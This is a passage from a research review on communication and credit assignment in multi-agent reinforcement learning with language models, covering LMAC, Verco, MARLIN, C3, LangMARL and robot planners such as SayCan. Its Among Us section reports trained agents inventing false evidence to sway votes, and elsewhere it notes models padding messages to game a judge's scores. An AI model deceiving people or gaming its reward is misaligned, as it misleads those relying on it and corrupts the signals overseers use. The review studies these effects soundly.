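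The agents scored poorly at recovering the Overseer's position, so in the first revision the LLM added the Overseer's relative position and recent history. Some Banelings still could not identify the teammates they saw, so the second revision added a fixed anchor point centred on the Overseer and an identity for each teammate in view. These additions presumably let agents combine their separate sightings into one map. Recovery rose after the first revision and imbalance fell after the second, as intended.

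On another map, three Banelings in a T-shaped corridor have to explode at the same moment, and none of them observes its own coordinates. There the first revision added the directions in which each Baneling could move. These hint at its position, because a unit that can't move left is probably next to a wall. The prompt had suggested sharing "movement possibilities", so the idea wasn't entirely the LLM's. But when Bae and colleagues tried a shorter prompt without such hints on these two maps, win rates fell only slightly, so the LLM doesn't seem to need much guidance.

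### How much of the gain comes from the design?

Once the program is fixed, the agents learn with QMIX, a standard method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a network used only in training combines these estimates into a value for the team. The agents receive the LLM's message through an encoder, which compresses each agent's history and message into 20 numbers. The encoder is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the state and predict which parts of the reconstruction are reliable. An additional consistency loss penalises content that is lost when the numbers are decoded and encoded again.

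Over five random seeds, the average win rate on StarCraft maps that require communication was 68.5% with the first program, 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two. With four other LLMs in place of GPT-4.1, the win rate after two revisions was between 79.8% and 81.9%.

The best evidence that the content of the messages matters is a test on the Overseer map, in which Bae and colleagues kept LMAC's training method but used messages from SMS, a system that learns what to send. The win rate fell from 96.2% to 59.0%, hardly better than the 56.1% that SMS achieved on its own. The training method also matters. Without the consistency loss, LMAC's average win rate fell to 66.5%, below the result for the unrevised program.

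It is less clear whether the recovery scores made the revisions work. In one test, Bae and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.5. If state values lie between 0 and 1, a decoder that answered 0.5 every time would have a squared error of at most 0.25 and would always pass, so the scores would give the LLM almost no information about what is missing. Yet the average win rate was 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 82.9% and 1.9 at the best setting. This is not a clean comparison, because changing $\alpha$ also changes what the encoder learns to predict. Still, an LLM might improve its program about as much if someone simply asked it twice to try again. Bae and colleagues report neither that control nor a comparison with a program written by a person, though both would be easy to run.

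### When sharing everything does harm

Instead of using designed messages, agents could simply send each other everything they observe. Bae and colleagues tested this with FullComm, a version of QMIX in which every agent receives every other agent's observation at each step. They used SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles in which the units and their positions change between episodes. The table gives win rates in per cent after 3 million training steps, with standard deviations over five seeds. In TarMAC, agents learn how much weight to give each message.

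| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMAC | 67.9 ± 2.8 | 58.0 ± 4.0 | 42.2 ± 4.4 |
| QMIX with the full state | 64.8 ± 2.8 | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 40.1 ± 3.4 |
| QMIX without messages | 61.7 ± 5.4 | 48.4 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 4.7 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 ± 2.2 | 22.6 ± 2.1 | 15.5 ± 2.2 |
| FullComm | 18.4 ± 1.7 | 16.9 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 1.8 |

LMAC's lead over silent agents is useful but moderate, at 6 to 10 points, while FullComm's drop in performance is much larger. Extra information could never hurt a perfect learner, because it could ignore the information and play as before. The drop must therefore come from imperfect learning, and longer training might reverse some of it.

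The amount of information is not the problem either. On the Terran battles, each agent's observation has 82 numbers, so with five agents a FullComm agent receives 410. Agents that received the 120-number true state on top of their own observation had only 202 numbers and did slightly better than silent agents. FullComm's 410 numbers can describe the same enemy five times, each time from a different observer's position, and the network has to learn from reward that these are all one enemy.

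Extra information can lower performance even when agents send no messages. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Wu and Wu, 2025) trained ordinary QMIX agents with different sight ranges. On one StarCraft map, the win rate fell from 69% to 57% to 19% as the sight range grew from 9 to 15 to 21. On another it fell from 45% to 23% to 12%, and on a third it fell only slightly. In these runs, the central learner used all the agents' observations joined together instead of the true state. Sight range made less difference when the learner had the true state, so the parallel with FullComm is imperfect.

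In a further experiment, Liao and colleagues isolated the effect of redundancy. They let eight agents see the whole map and built the central learner's input from more and more of the agents' observations. Each added observation mostly repeated what was already there, and the win rate still dropped. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) had raised a similar concern, that repeated features make the input larger without adding information, and tested an input with them removed.

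Messages may also contain misleading material. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) set random parts of trained agents' processed messages to zero, and some of the altered versions played better than the intact ones. This suggests that the deleted parts were misleading the agents, but if one tries enough random deletions, a few will improve play by luck.

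TarMAC also performed poorly outside Bae and colleagues' experiments. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) compared several systems on a hunting game that punishes agents for attacking prey alone. With the harsher penalties, CommNet and the paper's own system earned positive rewards, but TarMAC and MASIA did not.

LMAC also outscored the agents that had the full state, by 2 to 3 points on SMACv2 and by more in a football simulation. The SMACv2 gaps are all less than two standard errors. For football, Bae and colleagues suggest that the full state has too many numbers and slows learning, but they list its size as 22 or 26 numbers, compared with 148 on the Overseer map. A more likely explanation is that LMAC's agents have the encoder and its extra training objectives, while the agents with the full state have neither. Giving the full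 state to LMAC's encoder would show whether this is right.

### Is knowing the state the right goal?

State reconstruction was already a training objective for messages before LMAC. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) introduced MASIA, whose agents combine the messages they receive into a summary meant to reflect the whole situation. The summaries had to be both sufficient and compact, for much the same reason that FullComm fails. LMAC instead uses reconstruction to find faults in a program. One practical advantage is that the recordings need not show good play. LMAC won 95.7% of games on the Overseer map with recordings of agents that acted at random, almost the same as before.

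But a team can do well without knowing the state. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict what the others will choose. Agents that observed nothing scored about 9 because they had all settled into predictable habits. The best agents with observations scored nearly 10. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed routines, every type of team dropped below 5.

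Agents can also know the state and still fail to coordinate. For example, ten Banelings may all know where the Roach is but attack at different times. The state includes teammates' positions but not their next actions, and LMAC's agents have to learn those from reward. *M2I2* (2025) trains agents to predict the team's joint actions as well as reconstruct the state.

Another option is to judge the LLM's code by how well the agents perform. In *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025), an LLM writes new reward functions and functions that add computed features to each agent's observations. The system tests each candidate in a shortened training run and shows the LLM the best ones for the next round. On a task where agents had to spread out over landmarks, the share of landmarks covered rose from 24% to 75% with one learning algorithm. LERO's agents send no messages, and the new rewards account for some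 of the gain. Its test is closer to what a designer wants, but every candidate requires a training run, while an LMAC decoder takes about nine minutes to train.

### What a fixed program can carry

LMAC needs a state made of named quantities, a record of their true values, and someone to describe them. A simulator supplies all three, but a robot's camera doesn't supply any of them directly, and images are left to future work. LMAC also takes longer to train than agents that don't communicate, at 8 hours 47 minutes on the Overseer map compared with 5 hours 42 minutes for QMIX. The design does tolerate some change. When Bae and colleagues swapped starting positions or reduced visibility on the three-Baneling map, the win rate stayed within two percentage points of the original 75.2%.

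The program takes all the agents' observations as input. In the first Overseer program, the message depends only on what the Overseer sees, so the Overseer could compute it alone. But the format also allows the LLM to write a message that combines several agents' observations, and computing that message during play would require a central computer.

People can learn what the agents are telling each other by reading the code or the LLM's explanation of it. Both describe the rule for every message, which is more than LangGround offers. But either could be wrong. If the LLM picked the wrong column of the observation, for example, the code might send a distance labelled as a coordinate. The program would still run without an error, so the only sign of the mistake would be a low recovery score.

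In LMAC, the LLM designs the protocol rather than writing or interpreting messages at run time. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt nonetheless group it with other systems in which an LLM mediates communication between agents. LMAC is good evidence that an LLM can pick out useful information from a task description, but its agents never send sentences, so it is not evidence that sentences are a good way to send that information. The rule for sending is public, but each team still learns its own way of responding, and Bae and colleagues did not test whether a person or an unfamiliar agent could join a team by following the program.

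A fixed program also can't report anything its author left out. If a cliff collapsed and blocked the Banelings' route, the Overseer might see it happen, but none of the numbers it sends would represent the collapse. An agent that can compose messages while it acts could try to report it.

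## How can agents that talk while acting learn which messages help?

An agent that writes its own sentences can report the collapsed cliff, but it can also write "Good luck, everyone" or report a collapse that never happened. It has to learn which messages help, and it learns this slowly from the team's reward. Several systems avoid the problem by letting language models talk during the task while using reward to train only the actions.

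### Talk that reward leaves alone

*Verco* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) builds agents for the cooking game Overcooked around LLaMA-7B, a fairly small language model. Each agent has a message module, which takes what the agent sees and writes a short sentence to its teammate, and an action module, which picks a move based on the agent's own view and the teammate's sentence. The two modules share the language model, but each adds its own small set of weights, so training one doesn't disturb the other.

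The message module learns first by imitation. GPT-4 receives every agent's observations and writes a message of at most ten words for each agent to send. The module learns to write the same message from its own agent's observations alone. The message module is then frozen, and only the action module learns from reward.

The action module chooses among the legal moves using the probability the language model assigns to the wording of each one, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If "pick up the tomato" gets 0.03, "pick up the bowl" gets 0.01 and nothing else is legal, the agent picks up the tomato three times out of four. Reward gradually shifts these probabilities.

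The test was a 7-by-7 kitchen where two cooks make salads, each seeing only the 5-by-5 square around it. The right dish earns 1, chopping the right item earns 0.2, and each collision subtracts 0.01. The most informative baseline is TWOSOME, which also fine-tunes a language model to choose moves but sends no messages. Over four seeds, Verco earned more reward per episode than TWOSOME, CommNet, a numeric policy without messages, and GPT-4 choosing moves without training on the task. The results are shown as learning curves, so the size of the lead is hard to measure. In one replay, Alice suggested that Bob fetch the tomatoes and Bob suggested that Alice fetch the bowl, so they went separate ways. TWOSOME's agents both went for the tomato and got in each other's way.

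The imitation stage has a problem because GPT-4 sees the whole team's observations, while the module that copies it sees only one agent's. If GPT-4 has Alice write "the tomato is behind you" because it can see Bob's corner of the kitchen, Alice's module learns to write that sentence without seeing any tomato, so at best it learns to guess well. The action module might learn to discount such guesses, but the message module can't learn to stop making them because it is frozen.

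FAMA, an earlier system, takes a method for training a single language-model agent with rewards and extends it to teams of agents. According to Li and colleagues, who were proposing a competing system, FAMA's agents select each message from a list written in advance, and experience in the environment doesn't improve their selection. Using a list avoids searching through all possible sentences, but the agents can't send a better message than the list contains.

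In *MARLIN* (Godfrey, Hunt and Soorati, 2024), the talk is temporary. Two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, and must swap ends. Most layouts have a side slot where one robot can wait. A Llama 3.1 8B model, used without further training, speaks for each robot, and the two models take turns proposing and criticising moves until they agree or run out of messages. One model acts as leader, because chat models otherwise tend to defer to each other.

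An ordinary numeric policy runs alongside the talkers and is trained with a standard method called MAPPO. MAPPO uses a central critic, a network that takes both robots' positions and goals as input during training and predicts the remaining reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic predicted.

The system switches between the language models and the policy based on their scores. Each chooses the moves for an initial batch of episodes. After that, the system follows a negotiated plan if it has stored one that worked perfectly from the current state, or if recent performance is below the language models' average. Otherwise, the policy chooses. The system also has a 10% chance of switching halfway through an episode. The policy learns from all the episodes, including those where the language models chose the moves.

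Here is the average share of the distance to their goals that the robots covered, where 1 means that both arrived.

| Corridor | MAPPO, episode 100 | MARLIN, episode 100 | MAPPO, episode 1,600 | MARLIN, episode 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots, asymmetrical | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Two slots, symmetrical | 0.867 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| One slot | 0.716 | 0.907 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
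| Two paths | 0.777 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Maze-like | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.821 | 1.000 |

Negotiation clearly improved early performance everywhere except in the maze, where the benefit came later. By the end, most of the gaps were small. On two real wheeled robots in the maze, MARLIN again got close to a perfect score sooner than plain MAPPO, which eventually scored slightly higher. Two smaller language models that could run on a local server averaged only 0.15 and 0.20 when tried as replacements.

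The learned policy receives four numbers, which give the robot's own position and its goal. It can't see the other robot or receive messages, so it must have learned a habit, such as one robot always pulling into the slot, which agents can learn without communicating. MARLIN is good evidence that language models can speed up the training of a policy that doesn't use messages. It's weaker evidence that negotiation helps, because Godfrey and colleagues compared it with MAPPO and with negotiation alone, but not with one language model planning for both robots, which might have done just as well.

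### One score for a whole conversation

Verco, FAMA and MARLIN don't use reward to change what the agents write. Doing so is difficult when the team shares one reward. If a team exchanges twenty messages and wins, training makes all twenty more likely, including unhelpful ones such as "Good luck, everyone". After a loss, it makes all of them less likely. This works in principle, because a helpful message appears in more wins than losses and the differences add up over time.

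The trouble is how long that takes. Say a particular sentence raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which is a lot for one sentence. The result of a single game has a variance of about 0.25, so after $n$ games with the sentence and $n$ without it, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For the 5-point difference to reach two standard errors,

$$n \approx \frac{0.5}{0.025^2} = 800$$

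So it takes about 1,600 games to get moderately good evidence about one sentence in one situation, and a language model may never write the same sentence twice. A neural network can apply what it learns about one sentence to similar ones, which helps a lot, but it still has to find a small effect in very noisy results.

Working out how much each message contributed is a form of credit assignment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes two problems that arise without it. An agent that does almost nothing gets the same credit as its teammates, and an agent's objection that a plan won't work gets no more credit than routine chatter, even if it rescues the run. Both problems get worse as runs get longer, and the AI company Moonshot has reported coordinated runs of up to 4,000 steps.

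### Paying a speaker for changed beliefs

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used reward to train what agents say in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simplified version of the game Among Us, in which five players move around a small grid of rooms. Four are crewmates with tasks to complete, and one is an imposter who secretly kills crewmates. Players see only the room they are in, and a crewmate sees nothing while working on a task. When someone reports a body, the living players each speak twice, in random order, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their tasks.

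The players are language models with 1.5 billion parameters that receive everything as text and choose both their moves and what they say. Crewmates get a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. This reward is little help in learning to discuss anything, because a crewmate can vote for the imposter and still lose, or vote for an innocent player and win. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a model that was already good at spotting imposters on this reward alone, it soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

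To solve this, the environment asks every living crewmate, before the discussion and between messages, whom it would vote for right now. The answers don't affect the game, but training uses them twice.

The first use is a listening loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a crewmate gives to the true imposter. The loss falls from 1.39 at $p = 0.25$ to 0.92 at $p = 0.40$. Lowering it teaches crewmates to identify the imposter from what they have seen and heard. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the imposter's identity as the correct answer.

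The second use is a reward for speaking. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter after message $t$, and $B_{t'}$ the same sum just before it. The speaker earns

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

If three crewmates' beliefs each rise from 0.25 to 0.40, the sum rises from 0.75 to 1.20 and the speaker earns 0.45. If the next speaker repeats the accusation and no one's belief changes, that speaker earns nothing, so agents can't easily earn more by talking more. Zhang reports that when a judge scores each message instead, models pad their messages to pick up partial credit.

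Guessing doesn't pay either. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, and an accusation always raises the accused player to 0.40 and lowers the other three to 0.20. A speaker who accuses at random hits the imposter one time in four, so the average belief in the true imposter afterwards is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.40 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.20 = 0.25$$

which is where it started. A speaker profits only if its accusations are right more often than chance.

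However, the reward depends on what listeners end up believing, so a made-up reason can work as well as a real one. A crewmate that rightly suspects Green gets a higher reward by claiming to have seen Green leave the room containing the body, even if the crewmate saw no such thing. The trained crewmates sometimes invented evidence like this, which Sarkar and colleagues consider potentially dangerous outside the game.

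### What the survey questions bought

In the standard setting of four rooms and four tasks per crewmate, the untrained model and a version with 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of games. Training on the game's reward alone raised the win rate well above both. Adding the listening loss produced another large increase. Adding the speaking reward as well produced a relatively small further gain, which brought the win rate to about twice that of crewmates trained on the game's reward alone.

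Most of the improvement came from teaching the agents to listen, although the method was meant to teach speaking. Crewmates trained with the listening loss but no speaking reward already shared their suspicions in coherent sentences. This may be because a language model has read many accusations and can produce a passable one without further training, but has had no practice in working out from a few reports of who was in which room that Green is the killer. Once the listeners can use good messages, those messages win more games, so the speaker also learns a little from the game's own reward.

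These comparisons used an imposter that had not adapted to the crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters to lower the crewmates' belief in the truth, trained new crewmates against them, and repeated the process. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the seed. The imposters learned to accuse others in the crewmates' style, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes supported these accusations.

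The researchers always kept one crewmate fixed at an earlier stage of training, because a team's reward does little to favour conversation. When all the crewmates learned together, some teams learned to say nothing, so that only the imposter spoke, and then to vote out whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game against an imposter that didn't know the trick. A fixed teammate that keeps talking stops this strategy from working. The researchers also had to penalise departures from the original model's wording, because without a strong enough penalty the messages turned into random tokens, an extreme case of language drift.

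The trainer has to know who the imposter is, and someone has to decide in advance that the imposter's identity is the question that matters. The first condition is easy to meet in a simulator. LMAC's recovery score also requires knowing the true state, because it compares that state with what a receiver can work out. In the game with the Overseer and the Banelings, the survey question could be "Where is the Roach?" It's much harder to find a single question for a kitchen, where the useful message might be about a tomato, a blocked doorway or who should do the chopping.

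### Replace one message and run the rest again

A more direct way to learn how much a message helped is to replace it with another and compare the outcomes. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method called C3. In the four-room game, C3 would keep the scout's view fixed, have the scout send "cellar" in one run and "kitchen" in another, and let the hunter finish the round each time.

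Their main system has two agents that solve maths problems. One writes a plan and the other follows it and gives an answer. C3 keeps everything up to the plan, asks the first agent for two alternative plans, and has the second agent attempt the problem four times with each. Suppose plan A leads to three correct answers out of four and plan B to one. Each plan's credit is its own success rate minus that of the alternative:

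$$\text{credit}_A = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5, \qquad \text{credit}_B = 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$$

With more than two alternatives, the method subtracts the average of all the others. No one has to define what makes a plan good, and the only ground truth required for training is the correct final answer.

With only eight attempts, a credit of 0.5 could easily be luck. If each attempt has about an even chance of success, the difference between the averages of two groups of four has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Training averages over thousands of such comparisons, so the errors tend to cancel out as long as they don't all point the same way.

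To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative plans using four attempts each and compared the ranking with one based on 16 new attempts. The rank correlation was 0.69. This left little room for improvement, since the correlation between two separate sets of 16 attempts was only 0.73. A learned critic, trained on the same runs to predict a plan's value, reached only 0.29. The gap is striking because many RL systems depend on learned critics. However, this critic had to evaluate whole paragraphs of mathematical text, a much harder task than evaluating the 13 numbers that MAPPO's critic receives in a corridor.

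Training with C3 also improved the pair's answers. With answers limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the pair scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for MAPPO. On an easier set of school problems, C3 and the shared-score method tied at 93.4%. In a second experiment with a 2,048-token limit, C3 raised the average over four benchmarks by only 2.3 points over the untrained model, and MAPPO raised it by 1.2. Each method was trained only once in that experiment. Part of the large gain on MATH500 may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

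The method struggles with long chains of agents. One test split the attempts for each opening message into two halves and compared how the halves ranked the messages. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The ten-agent correlation was low mainly because the first agent's choice of words hardly affected the final answer, which left almost nothing to rank, and less because of noise.

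Deleting a message and rerunning is a simpler test, but it only measures how much it matters that the agent sent anything at all. If the second agent fails when it gets an empty plan, even a bad plan will look valuable.

C3 requires that the saved record contain everything that could affect what happens next. Careful logging is enough for agents that only exchange text, but not for a robot in a real corridor, because restoring the conversation doesn't put the robot back where it was.

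### A critic that writes its verdict

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit through written explanations instead of the numbers used by the methods so far. It improves the written instructions that each agent follows and leaves the language models' weights unchanged. After an episode, an LLM critic reads the complete record and explains how each agent's actions helped or hurt the team. Another LLM turns each explanation into suggested changes to that agent's instructions. The system merges the suggestions from several episodes, drops those that conflict, and rewrites the instructions. The agents then play without the critic.

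Written feedback can include details that a single number can't. A cook agent given a credit of −0.5 learns that something went wrong, but with a written explanation it can also learn that it left the onions where its partner couldn't reach them.

On a soup-making version of Overcooked, LangMARL had the highest reward in all five kitchens, including one where it got 184.4 and the best competitor got 163.8. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons must roll a ball along, a team of 20 scored 22.9 compared with 14.3. The lead was smaller on text tasks, at 73.2% against 70.1% for writing code and 60.2% against 59.1% for answering questions that need several facts. All the competitors write or revise prompts, so these results don't show how LangMARL compares with agents whose weights are trained on reward. When Yao and colleagues replaced the individual verdicts with feedback on the team as a whole,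 performance clearly dropped.

LangMARL uses an LLM critic to assign each agent credit for everything it did in an episode, without crediting messages separately. The critic can blame the wrong agent when reading a long record, and the method doesn't rerun the episode to check. Yao and colleagues judge the critic by the team's scores and by examples of agents settling into useful roles. A more direct, C3-style test would change the action the critic blames, continue the episode from there and check whether the result improves.

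### Credit for single tokens, with hindsight

Agents often correct each other in conversation. For example, one agent makes an arithmetic mistake, and another points it out two messages later. A shared reward does not use these corrections. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to give each token of the earlier message its own credit.

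A separate language model reads the next few messages and extracts facts, such as "the sum is 14". The agent's own model then goes over the original message twice, once with those facts in its prompt and once without. The credit for each token is the difference in log probability:

$$\delta = \log p_{\text{with facts}} - \log p_{\text{without}}$$

If the agent wrote "12" with probability 0.60 and the fact lowers that probability to 0.15, the token's credit is $\log(0.15/0.60) = -1.39$. Words the fact doesn't affect keep the same probability and get zero credit. Training therefore discourages the wrong number but not the correct sentence around it. The system, OPSD4MAS, adds this credit to ordinary reward training and gives it less weight as training goes on.

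In tests on six sets of maths problems, agents trained this way solved 8.9 percentage points more problems on a single try than agents trained with outcome rewards alone. The largest gain was 20 points in the share of problems solved at least once in four tries. This was on competition sets of 30 problems, where 20 points is six problems.

Agents that learned from later conversation in the form of raw messages, unfiltered facts or partly filtered facts did worse than they did with reward alone. The filter that improved results keeps a fact only if it raises the token probabilities of a response that led to better results than usual, or lowers those of a response that led to worse ones. This protects the agent from a teammate's false corrections, but if an agent's message was right and the team failed for another reason, the filter will tend to discard a later remark that supports the message.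 Token-level credit of this kind can show where in a message the problem lies, but whether the message is treated as having a problem at all depends mostly on the shared reward.

### How few methods credit a message

Zhang's survey covers work up to 4 May 2026 and classifies 84 papers, systems and benchmarks by the smallest unit that receives a reward or credit. Of the 48 entries where this applies, that unit is the agent in 23, the role in 10, a central organiser's decisions in 8, the turn in 5 and the individual message in only 2. One of those two rewards messages by the outcome of a debate. The other, C3, is the only entry that estimates what would have happened with a different message. Zhang alone selected the entries and doesn't present them as a complete list. More work has come out since, including OPSD4MAS and a method that reruns a conversation with one message removed, but message-level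 credit is still clearly rare.

One reason is the amount of computation required. With four alternatives per message and four continuations of each alternative, a run of $K$ messages needs $16K$ reruns. Each rerun regenerates about half of the run on average, so the total is roughly $8K^2$ messages, which is 800 for a run of ten messages and 8 million for a run of a thousand. A system could test only a sample of its messages, but it would then need a way to guess which ones are worth testing.

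The kind of task matters too. C3 and OPSD4MAS, which assign credit in the finest detail, have been tested only on maths. In maths, the environment is only text, a computer can check the answer, and a message often contains much of the solution. In control tasks, where agents move around and see different things, a message is more likely to report one fact that the receiver might have discovered anyway. The evidence from control tasks consists of Verco's kitchen, MARLIN's corridors, LangMARL's two games and the Among Us study. Only the Among Us study rewards individual messages for their effect on other agents.

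Among Us would be a good setting for combining the two lines of work. Although it's a control task, researchers could in principle save and restore its simulator, and the players remember only text. Researchers could replace one accusation and play the game out many times to see whether the messages that change beliefs also change who wins. They may often be different messages, since a persuasive accusation matters little if the crew is one task away from winning, and a reminder to stay in pairs might save the game without changing anyone's suspicions.

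## Can a language-model planner direct a learned controller in words?

Agents that communicate as teammates can ignore each other's messages. A controller under a planner is less able to ignore commands, because its designers trained it to do what each command describes. The planner may still give the wrong command, or the controller may not manage to carry out a correct one.

### Subtasks as options

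The planner is usually a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It receives an image of the scene and writes a subtask. The controller turns that sentence and its own observations into movements, many times a second, until a stopping rule ends the subtask. The planner then receives a new image and writes the next subtask. If the hunter in the four-room game were a robot, the planner might write "go down to the cellar" and, once the robot reached the bottom of the stairs, "look behind the boiler".

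RL researchers had a theory of such extended actions long before language models. They call them options. In the standard definition, which *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an option has a starting condition for when it can begin, a policy that picks the moves, and a stopping condition for when it ends. The high level chooses a new option only when the previous one has ended. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) writes the choice at each step as

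$$\pi(o \mid o^-, s) = \beta(s, o^-)\,\pi_H(o \mid o^-, s) + \left(1 - \beta(s, o^-)\right)\mathbb{1}[o = o^-]$$

where $o^-$ is the option in progress, $\beta$ is the probability that it ends in state $s$, and $\pi_H$ is the high level's choice if it does. The last factor is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "go down to the cellar" has a 0.2 chance of ending at this step, and the planner would then pick "look behind the boiler" half the time. The robot starts looking behind the boiler with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and with probability 0.8 it carries on down the stairs.

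A controller that accepts sentences has, in effect, one option for every sentence it can follow. The controller is each option's policy, and the designer supplies a stopping rule. The starting condition is usually missing. For example, the instruction "pick up the apple" doesn't indicate whether an apple is within reach.

### Useful times feasible

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, an early and influential system from Google that gives a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. For every skill, a language model estimates how likely the description is to be the right next step for the user's request. A value function trained with reinforcement learning estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.

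Suppose a user has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. The language model might rate "pick up the sponge" 0.6 for usefulness, but the value function rates it only 0.1 for feasibility, so its score is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. "Find a sponge" gets 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.27, so the system chooses it. The system then adds that skill to the text and repeats the process until the language model's top-rated next step is "done".

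The value function comes from RL with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues trained the skills by both imitation and RL. The imitation policies succeeded more often, but the team still used the RL value functions to judge feasibility.

On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans were correct in the mock kitchen. The drop was largest on the 11 requests that depended on what the robot had already done or was holding, from 64% (seven requests) to 18% (two). When the researchers gave each whole request directly to the imitation policy, it completed none of the tasks.

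The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors and the value functions caused 35%. On long requests, the language model often finished early, for example after fetching one of two objects. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them. SayCan also adds each chosen skill to the language model's prompt whether or not the skill worked, so the model can plan from a false record of what the robot has done.

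### Google DeepMind's controlled comparison

Later planners write their own commands instead of choosing from a list. These systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) puts the main designs into one options-style loop and changes one part at a time.

Most of the tests used a simulated two-armed robot at a table with cups, cubes, fruit and dishes. Short tasks took a single action, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long tasks combined several, such as putting all three cubes in the green cup. Reasoning tasks described the objects indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each kind had five tasks, with 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial. A real robot also had to place fruit on plates of matching colours.

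| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Naive planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 fruits |
| Best design | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 fruits |

The naive planner saw raw camera images, had no memory, answered without reasoning first, and took back control on a timer. It made no difference on short tasks, where there is little to plan, but a large difference on the others. The best design reasoned before each command, had notes from earlier attempts, received a written description of the scene, and took back control when a checker judged the subtask complete.

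In simulation, the best design's scene description and checker also relied on privileged information, the simulator's record of which objects were touching. In separate runs, a planner with images alone succeeded on 38.8% of long tasks. Adding a scene description raised this to 47.9% when the description was based on boxes that a model had drawn around the objects, and to 52.4% when it used the contact data instead. So about two thirds of the description's gain was available from camera images. The researchers ran no such comparison for the checker, so 67.1% is an optimistic figure for a robot that has only cameras.

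A plain description without boxes or contact reports did slightly worse than images alone on long tasks and 6 points worse on reasoning tasks. Describing an image in words evidently helps only if the description accurately locates the objects.

On the real robot, the best design used boxes from camera images and a checker with no simulator information. If each fruit counts as an independent test, this design beat the controller alone by about four standard errors, but beat the naive planner by about 1.2. That is good evidence that using a planner helps, but weak evidence that this planner is better than the naive one. In simulation the standard errors are 1 to 1.5 points, but they come from repeating the same few tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much results would vary on new tasks.

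### Reasoning, stopping and remembering

The planners came from Google's Gemini 2.5 series. When the smallest, Flash-Lite, reasoned before answering, success rose from 48.7% to 58.2% on long tasks and from 58.5% to 75.2% on reasoning tasks. Flash, the next model up, gained 5 points on long tasks and less than 1 on reasoning tasks.

Model size mattered much less. With reasoning switched on, Flash-Lite scored 58.2% on long tasks, Flash 52.4%, and Pro, the largest, 53.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a small model has most of the knowledge these tasks need, and that a larger one might help with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine. This seems right, since the tasks rely on common facts, such as limes being sour.

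Hu and colleagues also compared three stopping rules. On long tasks, an eight-second timer gave 52.4% and the success checker 57.4%. Asking the planner to predict how long each command would take gave only 43.5%, probably because the controller's time varies between attempts. On reasoning tasks, adding only the checker to the standard setup gave 80.9%, the same as the full best design. When no reliable checker is available, they recommend a timer of four to eight seconds, because shorter intervals mean more calls to the planner and much longer ones use up the two minutes.

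To see how accurate the checker has to be, they flipped some of its verdicts at random. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success were much more damaging than missed successes, because the planner moved on to the next subtask with the current one unfinished. However, random flips understate the harm that missed successes can do. If a checker misses half of them independently, it misses three in a row only one time in eight, so the delay is short. Hu and colleagues point out that a real camera with the gripper blocking its view could keep missing the same success until something moved.

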